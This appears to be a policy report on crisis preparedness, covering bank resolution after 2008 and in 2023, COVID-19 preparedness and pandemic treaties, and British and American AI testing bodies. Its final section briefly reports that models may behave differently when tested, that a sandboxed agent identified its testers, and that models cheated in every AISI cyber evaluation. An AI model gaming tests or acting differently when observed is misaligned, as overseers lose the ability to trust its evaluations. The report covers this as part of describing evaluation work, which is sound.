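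The FDIC had planned for single large failures, not for hundreds of banks failing in quick succession. Between 2008 and 2013 it handled 489 failures, at a cost of about $72.5 billion. When buyers grew scarce, it revived an arrangement from the early 1990s, promising to cover most of a buyer's future losses on the failed bank's loans. The FDIC estimated that this saved $42 billion compared with paying off depositors and liquidating the banks.

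This improvisation depended on experience. The FDIC had handled more than 1,600 bank failures in the 1980s and early 1990s, so its staff knew which tools had worked. An AI agency could run exercises, but it would probably have handled no real emergencies before its first serious one.

The FDIC had no authority over Lehman Brothers, an investment bank, or AIG, an insurer. In *Inside the FDIC*, John Bovenzi, a former senior FDIC official, writes that the Treasury and the Federal Reserve lacked the FDIC's tested procedures and had to choose between bailouts and bankruptcy. Lehman filed for bankruptcy on 15 September 2008, which spread panic through the financial system. The next day, the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion in return for almost 80% of the company.

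In 2011 the FDIC estimated that with the powers it had since gained, it could have returned 97 cents on the dollar to Lehman's unsecured creditors, compared with the roughly 20 cents expected from the bankruptcy. The estimate assumes months of preparation and a willing buyer, and the FDIC had an interest in showing that its new powers would work. The Federal Reserve's leaders said they had no legal way to save Lehman, but economist Laurence Ball concluded from the records that they could legally have lent to it. If Ball is right, they had more options than they admitted, though a resolution regime would still have given them a better one than a bailout or bankruptcy.

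### The rescue law of 2008

On 20 September 2008 Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson asked Congress for $700 billion to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. The proposal was three pages long and would have barred courts from reviewing the Treasury's decisions. Treasury officials had outlined a similar plan that April, in a memo called "Break the Glass", but had kept it in reserve because they thought Congress would never agree before a crisis.

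Even during the crisis, the House of Representatives rejected the bill on 29 September by 228 votes to 205. The Dow Jones share index fell 778 points that day, its largest one-day point drop until then. On 1 October the Senate passed a revised bill that included tax breaks and raised the limit on insured deposits from $100,000 to $250,000. The House approved it on 3 October by 263 votes to 171, and President Bush signed it within hours.

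Congress had used its two weeks to add outside oversight and limits on executive pay. But on 14 October, eleven days after the law passed, the Treasury announced that it would put $250 billion directly into banks by buying their shares. Buying mortgage assets would have taken too long, partly because nobody knew what to pay for them. The law was broad enough to allow the change, and the April memo had listed buying shares as an alternative. The Treasury dropped its first choice, so the early work helped most by setting out a second option.

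Britain had already chosen to buy bank shares. The government bought £37 billion of shares in Royal Bank of Scotland and Lloyds Banking Group (Phillips, 2009) and indemnified the Bank of England for more than £200 billion in emergency lending. The act that had worked for Bradford & Bingley already allowed the government to nationalise these banks, but they were too large for anyone to sell or wind up over a weekend.

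### What governments built afterwards

The powers in Britain's emergency act lasted only a year, so Parliament had to replace them. The Banking Act 2009, which became law that February, lets the authorities sell a failing bank, run it as a bridge bank or nationalise it. It also created an insolvency procedure that puts repaying depositors first. In March the Bank of England used the act to sell most of the Dunfermline Building Society to a competitor over a weekend.

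In the United States, the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the FDIC power to wind up large financial companies that are not banks, which it had lacked when Lehman failed. The act also required large banks to write "living wills", plans for their own orderly failure. Regulators from the main financial centres agreed on Basel III, a set of standards that require banks to hold more capital to absorb losses and more assets they can quickly sell for cash. In 2009 the G20 turned an existing forum of regulators into the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial rules and in 2011 published a common standard for resolution regimes.

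Governments put these international standards into effect through their own laws rather than by treaty, which avoids ratification but lets each country delay or weaken them. Some of the standards have automatic triggers. Chatham House notes that a bank faces closer supervision and must hold more capital if it scores above a set threshold for its importance to the global financial system.

Under the new standards, authorities could also "bail in" a large bank. They would cancel its shares and turn some of its bonds into new shares, so that investors rather than taxpayers restored its capital. Authorities had much less experience with this method than with selling small failed banks.

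### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had about $209 billion in assets at the end of 2022. Its customers withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and by the next morning they had asked for another $100 billion. Regulators closed the bank on 10 March. The FDIC's first plan would have repaid insured deposits promptly and made uninsured depositors wait, although the great majority of the bank's deposits were uninsured. By the evening of Sunday 12 March, the authorities feared runs on other banks, and they used an exception in the law to protect every depositor.

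The Bank of England had to deal with the bank's British subsidiary, which held about £6.7 billion in deposits. On Friday evening it said it intended to put the subsidiary into the special insolvency procedure. Customers would have quickly received up to £85,000 each and waited for the rest. Technology companies warned they would be unable to pay their staff. Over the weekend the authorities looked for a buyer instead, and on Monday morning HSBC bought the subsidiary for £1. Depositors lost nothing and taxpayers put in no money.

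The Banking Act left the choice to officials, but it let them change their minds and carry out the new decision within a weekend. It also let the Treasury change other laws immediately, and the Treasury used this power to relax a rule that would have restricted HSBC's support for its new subsidiary. The sale still depended on HSBC wanting to buy the bank. For cases with no immediate buyer, Parliament passed a law in 2025 that lets the Bank of England use money from an industry levy to restore a failing bank's capital.

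A week later Switzerland faced a far bigger problem at Credit Suisse, one of about thirty banks that regulators considered important to the whole world economy. The bank had been losing customers for months after a series of scandals and losses. The Swiss authorities had a resolution plan that would have wiped out the shareholders and converted tens of billions of francs of bonds into shares, leaving Credit Suisse with new owners and plenty of capital.

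On 19 March the Swiss government instead used emergency powers under the constitution to push through the sale of Credit Suisse to its rival UBS for 3 billion francs. The government removed the shareholders' right to vote on the deal, promised to cover up to 9 billion francs of UBS's losses and guaranteed 100 billion francs of central bank loans. The regulator wiped out about 16 billion francs of Credit Suisse's riskiest bonds.

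The authorities had several reasons to set the plan aside. Finance minister Karin Keller-Sutter said that following it would have set off an international financial crisis. Nobody had ever bailed in a bank of this size, and investors were already nervous after the American failures. Forcing losses on bondholders could have frightened investors in other banks. American securities law might also have made it difficult to give new shares to bondholders in the United States. Credit Suisse's main problem was a loss of trust, and extra capital might not have persuaded customers to stay, whereas they already trusted UBS as a buyer.

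In its review later that year, the Financial Stability Board nevertheless treated the plan as a workable alternative. The authorities had prepared it well enough to use, but chose the sale instead. Having the plan may also have strengthened their position in the negotiations, though this is hard to establish. In 2022 the government had published the outline of a law for state-backed loans to failing banks. Parliament had not passed it, but the outline proved directly useful when the government introduced the scheme by emergency decree.

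By some measures the improvised deal worked well. UBS gave up the state guarantees within five months and taxpayers lost nothing. But the merger left Switzerland with a bank whose balance sheet was about twice the size of the national economy, which would make the next failure harder to handle. In October 2025 a Swiss court ruled that the regulator had unlawfully wiped out the bonds, and the regulator said it would appeal.

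### Whether crises make bad laws

Governments wrote much of the post-2008 law under pressure, and legal scholars disagree about whether such laws are any good. Roberta Romano argues in *Regulating in the Dark and a Postscript Assessment of the Iron Law* (2014) that they usually fit the problem badly. Politicians want voters to see them doing something, so they legislate before anyone understands what went wrong. They adopt proposals that advocates already had, often written for unrelated problems. The resulting law is hard to change. For example, after the accounting scandals of the early 2000s, Congress required companies to have auditors check their financial controls, and took eight years to exempt the smallest firms.

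Her objection applies directly to the advice to keep draft laws ready, since she blames ready-made proposals for much of the trouble. She also thinks Congress gave agencies more work than they could do well. Dodd-Frank is 848 pages long, compared with 37 for the main banking law of 1933, and it called for 400 new rules and 87 studies. By its first anniversary, regulators had missed 104 deadlines.

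Coffee (2012), in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank*, defends legislating after a crisis because he thinks reformers rarely get another chance. Banks are few, rich and better organised than investors, who are numerous and scattered. A crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise the public's anger into a law. Once the anger fades, the industry regains its influence, regulators enforce the law less firmly and legislators weaken it. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve". He accepts that crisis laws contain flaws, but says these usually disappear quickly as the industry recovers its power. He worries more that nobody will defend the useful parts. Even groups that represent investors may oppose limits on risk if they expect those limits to reduce lending and jobs.

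Both scholars give crises a central part in financial lawmaking. Ohlrogge (2022), in *Financial Crises and Legislation*, notes that this view is common among both supporters and critics of these laws. Romano (2024), in *Are There Empirical Foundations for the Iron Law of Financial Regulation?*, tested it on 25 important American banking laws passed between 1927 and 2010. Ten passed during a crisis or within two years of its end. These periods, as she defines them, cover about a quarter of the years, so Congress passed important banking laws about twice as often in them as at other times. The crisis laws also contained more regulation. But the other 15 laws passed in ordinary times, which is evidence against the view that only a crisis makes reform possible. Romano also concedes that more regulation is not necessarily bad policy, and her measures can't show whether the laws worked.

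The bank failures only partly support Romano's complaint about haste. The American rescue law was hurried and its original plan was wrong, but it was broad enough for the Treasury to change course. Britain's emergency act of 2008 was also hurried, but it worked for Bradford & Bingley seven months later. Romano's preference for waiting until people understand a crisis makes sense for permanent reforms, but a government with a failing bank can't wait. Careful preparation doesn't guarantee that a plan will suit the crisis either, since Switzerland had spent years on the plan it rejected.

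Coffee is right that reform came late, but Britain's delay doesn't fit his explanation well. The National Audit Office attributes the Treasury's inaction before 2007 to other priorities and a healthy economy, not to pressure from banks. His account of what happens after reform fits the American case better. Dodd-Frank applied stricter supervision to banks with more than $50 billion in assets. In 2015 Silicon Valley Bank's chief executive asked Congress to raise the threshold, and in 2018 Congress raised it to $250 billion but let regulators apply some rules to smaller banks. The Federal Reserve found in its review that the lighter approach had weakened supervision of Silicon Valley Bank before it failed. It also blamed the bank's managers and slow supervisors, so the old rules might not have saved the bank.

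Most of Dodd-Frank survived, as Romano's account would predict. She points out that large banks can tolerate expensive rules because the cost keeps smaller competitors out. Lloyd Blankfein, then head of Goldman Sachs, compared regulation to a moat around the bank's business. Medium-sized banks had more to gain from repeal, and the 2018 law gave them much of what they wanted.

The American regime that performed best in 2008 came largely from earlier crises. Congress created the FDIC in 1933, during the Great Depression, and added the 90-day limit and the least-cost rule in 1991, after hundreds of savings banks had failed. This is some support for waiting, because laws made in one crisis can prepare a country for the next, but only if the first crisis is survivable and the next one is similar.

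Romano proposes that crisis laws expire unless legislators renew them. Britain's emergency act set a time limit on its powers, and Parliament replaced it with a better law before they expired. But that was in February 2009, when the financial crisis was still severe and people were still paying attention. If a law expired in a quieter year, Coffee's account suggests that the industry would have the most influence over its replacement.

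## Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19

COVID-19 allows a much wider comparison than bank failures, which allow comparisons between only a handful of governments. In October 2019, about two months before the first known cases, researchers published a preparedness score for almost every country. If preparing early works, countries with high scores should generally have lost fewer people.

### The 2019 index

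The Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries from 0 to 100, using public information such as laws, published plans and official statistics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit, and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produced it, with research by the Economist Intelligence Unit. Four of the index's six categories covered preventing outbreaks, detecting them, responding quickly and treating the sick. Another covered compliance with international norms. The last, called the risk environment, covered political and social weaknesses such as ineffective government or public distrust of leaders.

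The United States came first with 83.5 and the United Kingdom second with 77.9. South Korea was ninth with 70.2, and New Zealand was 35th with 54. By the end of 2020, before vaccines had reached many people, COVID-19 had killed about 350,000 people in the United States and more than 70,000 in Britain. It had killed about 900 in South Korea, which has around three-quarters of Britain's population, and 25 in New Zealand.

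The United States ranked 175th for access to healthcare and got the lowest possible score for public confidence in government, but excellent laboratories and detailed plans raised its overall score. During an epidemic, good laboratories may not make up for patients avoiding the doctor because of the cost.

### Whether the scores predicted deaths

In one of the first tests of the index, Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, found that countries' scores had little relation to their COVID-19 death rates. Some other early studies found more deaths in countries rated as better prepared. This is partly because high-scoring countries tend to be rich, so they have more old people, who were far more likely to die of COVID-19. Rich countries also tend to count deaths more accurately.

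Two larger studies tried to correct for both problems and reached different conclusions.

In *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19*, Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues (2022) separately studied how many people caught the virus and what share of infected people died in 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021. They used statistical models to estimate what each country's figures would have been under average conditions. They adjusted infections for factors such as season, altitude, crowding and income, and deaths among the infected also for age, weight, smoking and air pollution. None of the 12 measures of preparedness they checked, including the index and its parts, matched the remaining differences between countries.

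Trust was a better predictor of infections. Countries where more people trusted the government, or agreed that "most people can be trusted", had fewer infections, though trust did not predict the share of infected people who died. If trust caused the difference, raising trust in government to at least Denmark's level in every country would have prevented about 13% of the world's infections, and doing the same for trust in other people would have prevented about 40%. But the study wasn't designed to establish causes. Trust between people also tends to be low where inequality and corruption are high, so the survey answers may partly reflect those.

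*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) measured outcomes in 183 countries with a single ratio. The numerator was estimated excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, meaning deaths above the number expected in normal times. The denominator was the number of people who would have died if each age group had died of COVID-19 at the American rate. A country that would have lost 100,000 people at American rates but lost 150,000 would have a ratio of 1.5. By this measure, a young country with a ratio of 1.5 did worse than the United States, even if a smaller share of its population died.

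Before this adjustment for age, higher scores were very weakly correlated with more deaths (0.11, which could easily be chance), but afterwards they were correlated with fewer (−0.39). With national income held constant, each extra five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower, which is about an eighth of the world average of 1.79. The United States was still an exception, with the highest score of any country but a higher ratio than 40 of the 57 high-income countries.

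It isn't obvious why the two studies disagree, but the most likely reason is that they measured different outcomes. If preparation slightly reduced both infections and the share of infected people who died, the effect might show up in total deaths but be too small to detect in either one alone. Bollyky and colleagues also adjusted for more national characteristics, which leaves less for preparedness to explain. Both studies used death estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle and allowed for age, income and unreported deaths. The edition of the index doesn't explain the disagreement, since Ledesma and colleagues got almost the same result with the 2019 scores as with the 2021 scores they mainly used.

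In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) found that among the larger EU countries and Britain, those with higher scores on the index tended to have more deaths early in the pandemic. By the end of 2020, scores and deaths were unrelated, and by July 2021, countries with higher scores tended to have fewer deaths. Well-prepared countries may have been better at vaccinating people than at stopping the first wave, but the sample is small.

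A bigger problem with the favourable result is that the benefit disappeared when Ledesma and colleagues repeated their analysis with excess-death estimates from the World Health Organization (WHO) or *The Economist*. For countries scoring below 40, the Seattle institute's estimates are generally two to three times WHO's. Many of these countries have no reliable death records, so every estimate comes from a model. Ledesma and colleagues suspect that the other two models rely too heavily on official counts, and cite a study in Zambia that found ten times as many COVID-19 deaths as the government had reported. They could be right, but a model that fills in missing deaths using signs of poverty and weak healthcare might also build in the relationship they were looking for. Three of the team worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which co-produces the index.

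Geography also mattered in a way the index doesn't measure. Islands can close their borders whether or not they have a good plan. According to a briefing from New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre, higher scores strongly predicted fewer deaths in non-island countries but had no meaningful relationship with deaths on islands.

Preparation probably helped on average, but nobody has established by how much. A country's rank on the preparedness index was a poor guide to how its government would perform, because the index listed plans and resources and couldn't measure whether a president would use them.

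### South Korea after MERS

South Korea had been through a smaller version of the same emergency five years before COVID-19, so its experience helps show what preparation does. In May 2015 a businessman came home from the Middle East with Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), which is caused by a relative of the COVID-19 virus. He visited three hospitals before anyone suspected MERS. The outbreak infected 186 people and killed 38, according to *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic*. Five patients infected 153 of the others, mostly in hospitals, so finding each case early was very important.

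South Korea was slow to expand MERS testing beyond its national disease agency, which ran every test at first. The agency brought in local government laboratories on 30 May, five commercial laboratories on 3 June and 40 hospitals on 6 June, by which time the number of new patients was starting to fall. Regulators had not approved any MERS test, so the hospitals had to use products sold only for research (Park, Kim and Lee, 2025, *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*).

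Parliament and the government then changed the law and the disease agency. The main changes were these:

- Regulators could approve a new diagnostic test temporarily in an emergency.
- The health ministry could employ 30 specialist outbreak investigators, and each large local government two.
- An emergency operations centre watched for outbreaks around the clock.
- Officials could publish where infected people had been, and have the police take people who refused a test to be screened and isolated.
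- People in quarantine could get paid leave, and hospitals that treated infected patients could get compensation.

The agency first used the emergency approval process in 2016, for Zika, a mosquito-borne virus. Approving tests and getting private laboratories running took about 60 days. Few people in South Korea caught Zika, so the delay did little harm, and the agency kept the procedures.

For COVID-19 the same work took 10 days. South Korea confirmed its first case on 20 January 2020. On 28 January, after only four cases, the agency invited companies to submit tests, and the next day it published its own testing method for them to copy. Regulators approved the first commercial test on 4 February. By 7 February, 47 medical institutions had passed a proficiency check and started testing, which raised national capacity from 2,000 to 20,000 people a day. On 18 February South Korea found a case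 in a member of a large church in the city of Daegu, and two days later the agency began testing about 9,000 of the church's members.

The United States found its first case at almost the same time and approved its first test on the same day.

| 2020 | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|
| First case announced | 20 January | 21 January |
| First test approved | 4 February | 4 February |
| Testing opened up to laboratories outside government | 7 February | 29 February |

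The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention developed the American test and sent kits to state laboratories, but many couldn't get them to work because of a faulty component. Hospitals and universities had designed their own tests, but once the government declared an emergency, they needed approval from the Food and Drug Administration to use them. The agency relaxed this rule on 29 February, after an emergency power meant to speed up testing had helped delay it for more than three weeks.

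The United States had been able to approve products in an emergency since 2004, and South Korean experts had recommended copying this power. Kim (2022), in *Biodefense and emergency use authorization*, attributes the difference between the two countries' versions to what each country feared. Congress created the American power after someone mailed anthrax to politicians and journalists in 2001. Officials focused their plans on getting medicine to people who had already been exposed, and even arranged for postal workers to deliver antibiotics to homes within 48 hours. South Korea designed its version for tests because undiagnosed patients had just spread a virus through its hospitals.

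South Korea's choice also had a drawback, because its power covered medical devices but not vaccines. It began vaccinating in February 2021, two months after the United States, though it had also been slow to order doses.

It's harder to say how much the MERS reforms achieved. South Korea was no quicker to involve private laboratories in 2020 than in 2015, taking 18 days from the first case compared with about two weeks for MERS. But in 2020 those laboratories had approved tests and could process more samples in three days than the whole country had tested during the MERS outbreak. They were also ready 11 days before the Daegu cluster was discovered. Without the reforms, South Korea would probably have faced that cluster with unapproved tests and far fewer of them, as it had faced MERS in 2015. Park and colleagues work for the disease agency, so they have some reason to present its record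 favorably, but the dates are on the public record.

Testing was only one reason for the low death toll. People remembered MERS and were willing to wear masks and follow advice. The government also improvised a good deal. Shin and Ki (2026), in *COVID-19 legislative response and challenges in Republic of Korea*, list the legal changes made after each outbreak, and the post-MERS list includes nothing on stockpiling medical supplies. When masks ran short in 2020, the government had to introduce new rules, including export bans. It also set up residential centres for milder cases and later increased the number of investigators from 30 to 100.

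Some of the earlier powers needed correcting too. Publishing patients' movements helped others work out whether they had been exposed, but it also revealed a lot about the patients' private lives. Later amendments limited what officials could publish and required them to delete the information when it was no longer useful.

South Korea is good evidence for preparing, although, like the American bank regulators, it had an earlier crisis to learn from. A country that waited to prepare until its first coronavirus outbreak in 2020 would not have had that experience.

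### Britain prepares for influenza

Britain had no MERS outbreak, but it had a pandemic plan. The UK COVID-19 Inquiry, chaired by the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded in its first report in July 2024 that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic. Its only pandemic strategy, written in 2011, was for influenza.

Planners' choice of influenza was reasonable, since it had caused most of the pandemics of the previous century, but they underestimated the threat from other diseases. The 2017 public risk register allowed for up to 750,000 deaths from pandemic influenza but only about 100 from a new infectious disease. That low estimate gave planners little reason to build a national testing system for such a disease.

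The influenza strategy also assumed that the virus would spread whatever the government did. It therefore focused on treating the sick and coping with the dead, and included little on stopping transmission. Officials had not seriously considered mass testing and contact tracing, whether they might have to order people to stay at home, or how such an order would affect schools and businesses. The Inquiry found that the government virtually abandoned the strategy when COVID-19 arrived.

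Officials had chances to notice the gap in 2016, when they held Exercise Alice, on a MERS outbreak, and the larger Exercise Cygnus, on influenza. Participants in Alice discussed quarantine and asked for a briefing on what South Korea had done, but the government didn't go on to build the capacity to test and trace on a large scale. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal later took staff away from pandemic work, though the Inquiry heard that some of those preparations proved useful.

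Other British preparations adapted well because they didn't depend on the type of virus. Oxford scientists had already tested a MERS vaccine that used a harmless virus to carry genetic material into the body. In 2020 they replaced the MERS gene with one from the new coronavirus and had a vaccine in trials by April. British regulators also had a legal power to authorise unlicensed medicines in an emergency, and in December Britain became the first country to approve a fully tested COVID-19 vaccine.

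This suggests that planning for one scenario is a mistake mainly when it determines what a government buys, whom it hires and which responses it considers. Rehearsing a specific emergency can still reveal problems that rehearsing a vague one would not. The Inquiry recommended assessing a wider range of scenarios and holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years. It also called for an independent body to check the government's preparations, because the scientific advisers had not challenged the government's assumptions enough.

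The danger of choosing the wrong scenario is probably greater with AI. In Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Not Just (Computer) Viruses*, Akash Wasil notes that scientists understand pathogens better than frontier models, and that AI could cause several different kinds of emergency. A government that rehearsed only cyberattacks might have expert staff and good plans but not know who could order a company to shut down a model.

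Britain also acted late, which a better plan might not have fixed, since ministers could have acted sooner with the plans they had. In its second report, in November 2025, the Inquiry called February 2020 "a lost month". It cited modelling that suggested a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths in England during the first wave. That estimate is uncertain, but infections were doubling every few days, so a week made a large difference.

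### The health regulations and the Pandemic Agreement

International rules on disease went through the same cycle of drafting, neglect and crisis. By the 1990s countries had to report only cholera, plague and yellow fever to WHO. In 1995 WHO's members asked for broader rules, but work moved slowly until 2003. That year SARS, another coronavirus disease, spread to more than two dozen countries and killed almost 800 people. Governments adopted the new International Health Regulations in 2005, and the rules took effect in 2007.

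The International Health Regulations cover any event that might become an international health emergency, including outbreaks of new diseases. A government must tell WHO about such an event within 24 hours of assessing it. Countries also had until 2012 to build the basic ability to detect and respond to outbreaks, but most missed the deadline. The head of WHO can declare an international emergency after consulting a committee of experts, but the recommendations that follow are not binding.

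WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January 2020 but couldn't agree on whether the outbreak was an emergency. WHO declared one on 30 January, when it knew of 98 cases and no deaths outside China. An earlier declaration might have helped a little, but many governments did very little for weeks after this one. WHO's own procedures were also slow. It took 64 days from the declaration to list a laboratory test for emergency use, and by then South Korea's first wave was over and the world had more than a million confirmed cases.

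Governments amended the International Health Regulations in June 2024. The changes created a higher level of alarm, called a "pandemic emergency", and required each country to name an authority responsible for carrying out the rules. The United States opted out, but the changes still took effect in September 2025, only 15 months after adoption, because amendments bind every member that doesn't opt out in time.

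The Pandemic Agreement has taken longer. Governments decided to negotiate it in December 2021, while the pandemic was still killing thousands of people a day. They missed their first deadline, in May 2024, and adopted the text on 20 May 2025. By then the United States had left the talks and was leaving WHO. Chatham House complains that provisions on sharing vaccines and paying for preparedness are either missing from the text or not binding.

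The negotiators had also postponed the hardest part, an annex on sharing samples of dangerous pathogens and the benefits of studying them. Poorer countries don't want to hand over samples and then wait for the resulting vaccines, as many did in 2021. Under the agreement, participating manufacturers would offer WHO 20% of their production during a pandemic, at least half of it free. Countries still have to agree how this would work before they can sign or ratify the agreement.

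Negotiators were supposed to finish the Pandemic Agreement's annex on pathogen access and benefit-sharing (PABS) by May 2026, but gave themselves another year. In July the African countries and the European Union proposed rival systems. Buder's *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (2026) explains that they disagreed about who should hold the samples and genetic data, on what terms others could use them, and when a company would owe something in return. In September the negotiators were still discussing which pathogens the system would cover. Some delegations saw no reason to rush, according to Ramakrishnan's *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (2026). But one of the agreement's original negotiators was warning about lost momentum (Health Policy Watch, *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum*, 2026).

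Brazil's ambassador Tovar da Silva Nunes reported considerable progress on both access and benefits after two more weeks of talks in November, according to News.at's *WHO meldet Fortschritte bei Verhandlungen über Pandemie-Abkommen* (2026). The target is now May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

Almost seven years after the start of a pandemic that killed millions of people, no new pandemic treaty is in force. Disputes during the pandemic made some of the negotiations harder. Governments agreed on the 2005 International Health Regulations faster after SARS, a far smaller disaster, partly because work on them had begun eight years before the outbreak. Those regulations also left out most of the questions about money and vaccines that have delayed the Pandemic Agreement. Even if governments settle the agreement's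 annex in May 2027, 60 of them will have to ratify the agreement before it takes effect.

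## Government AI testing bodies in the United Kingdom and the United States

Britain opened its National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) in October 2016, seven months before the WannaCry ransomware attack. The government merged several computer-security teams into the centre, which it made part of GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, so that ministers and companies had one obvious place to go for technical advice. Over the weekend after the attack, the centre published guidance and warned that more infections would be discovered when offices reopened on Monday. It later concluded that North Korean hackers were very probably responsible.

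The NCSC did much less to limit the damage. The National Audit Office found that every infected health service organisation was running a version of Windows that lacked the latest security update or that Microsoft no longer supported. The health service's IT body had told hospitals in March and April to install the update, but the health department had no formal way of checking whether they had. Without the NCSC, ministers would probably have taken longer to understand the attack, but it would have hit much the same hospitals.

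Britain and the United States have built government bodies to test AI models. These bodies can find out that a model is dangerous, but they can't force anyone to act on it.

### What a testing body needs

Testing a frontier model takes specialists who know how to draw out its most dangerous abilities. A government without them has to rely on the developer's account of what a model can do. Governments pay less than AI companies, but they can still recruit quickly, as UK AISI did. It hired 23 researchers between October 2023 and February 2024, according to the AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work*, and had more than 30 by May.

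The specialists need computing power because AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, generally do better the longer they can work. A body that can run only short tests will underestimate them. When AISI tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on simulated cyberattacks, it let the model use up to 100 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models read and write) in each attempt. The model's performance was still improving at that limit, AISI reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.

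They also need access to the model, preferably before its release, so that the government learns what it can do before criminals do. Ideally the developer also supplies a version with reduced safeguards, since a test of the public version may measure only how well the safeguards work, and somebody may later bypass them.

Developers won't share unreleased models with a body that might leak them, and intelligence agencies won't share what they know about weapons with people who lack security clearance. Testers may also have to keep secrets from the model because, as Somani and colleagues point out, models may behave differently when tested. In April 2026 AISI described putting an agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer environment, and trying to hide who was running it. The agent still named AISI and identified one of its human operators.

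A badly designed test can produce a wrong result. In July 2026 AISI reported that models had cheated in every one of its cyber evaluations. If testers don't notice the cheating, they may credit a model with a skill it doesn't have.

Finally, somebody has to get the results to an official who can act on them, because even a correct finding can achieve very little otherwise. The hospitals that WannaCry infected had received an accurate warning weeks before the attack.

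### Britain's institute

The British government announced the AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit. The institute grew out of a taskforce the government had set up that spring with £100 million. By February 2024 it was testing models before their release. In April it agreed to run joint tests with its new American counterpart, and late that year the two institutes tested OpenAI's o1 and an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

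In February 2025 the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and narrowed its work. The government said the institute would no longer study bias or freedom of speech, but would gain a team to research criminal misuse of AI with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

AISI is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). DSIT (2025) budgeted £66 million for it in the 2025–26 financial year and £60 million a year for the next four years, to "maintain current operations". Inflation means a flat budget buys slightly less each year, while the models AISI tests become more capable and more expensive to test. In its latest annual report, DSIT said the institute had tested more than 30 advanced models, employed over 100 technical staff and had access agreements with the major frontier developers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri add that the institute's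 tests have exposed dozens of vulnerabilities and that ten other countries have set up similar bodies, often with British help.

Britain's legal position has hardly changed. The Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election. In November 2026 the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee still listed the lack of any statutory power to obtain models as one of ten gaps in British AI safety policy, in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). Britain still had no legal right to see unreleased models after three years, although it had taken only about three months to start testing them.

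### The American body

The US Commerce Department created an AI Safety Institute in November 2023 on President Biden's instructions (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which writes technical standards. In August 2024, the institute signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic.

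The Trump administration kept the institute but changed its purpose. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), complaining that earlier officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. Its current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, includes testing models for cyber, biological and chemical risks under voluntary agreements. CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations and coordinates with the defence and energy departments and the intelligence agencies.

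CAISI has had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, and dismissed him within days. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him, according to Fortune (2026). Fall resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has also run CAISI since then.

The centre gained wider access during this period. On 5 May it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These cover testing before and after release, and developers may supply models with some or all safeguards removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). MeriTalk reported that CAISI had by then renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to match the new administration's priorities.

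A month later, White House officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while they carried out a new executive order, according to unnamed Wall Street Journal sources cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Since June, NIST has published assessments of three Chinese models, guidance on responding to incidents, and draft advice on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous things. A November Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, therefore went too far in reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research altogether. But NIST lists no comparable report on an American model since the joint tests of late 2024, even though American models are more capable than Chinese ones.

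Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked CAISI staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that politics will now affect the centre's findings. Others think being closer to the president could bring it more influence and money.

The Associated Press reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is allocated $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) receives. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts CAISI's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that CAISI would need at least $84 million to do all the work assigned to it in the administration's AI Action Plan.

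Both budgets are tiny compared with those of the companies. The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion in 2024 on computing power for research and training. At that rate, OpenAI would have spent AISI's annual budget in about six days and CAISI's in less than one. Developers have spent far more since. Testing a model costs much less than building one, so governments don't need to match this spending, but they do have to compete with the companies for researchers and computers.

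### The response to Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. It said the model was so good at hacking that only selected organisations could use it, to give them time to fix their software before others had similar tools. Outsiders had reason to be sceptical because the announcement was also good publicity. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, governments wanted independent verification.

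AISI already had early access and had been running the same kinds of cyber tests since 2023, so it could compare Mythos with earlier models. It published its results within two weeks.

The simpler tests were "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Mythos completed 73% of the expert-level challenges, and no model had completed any at that level before April 2025.

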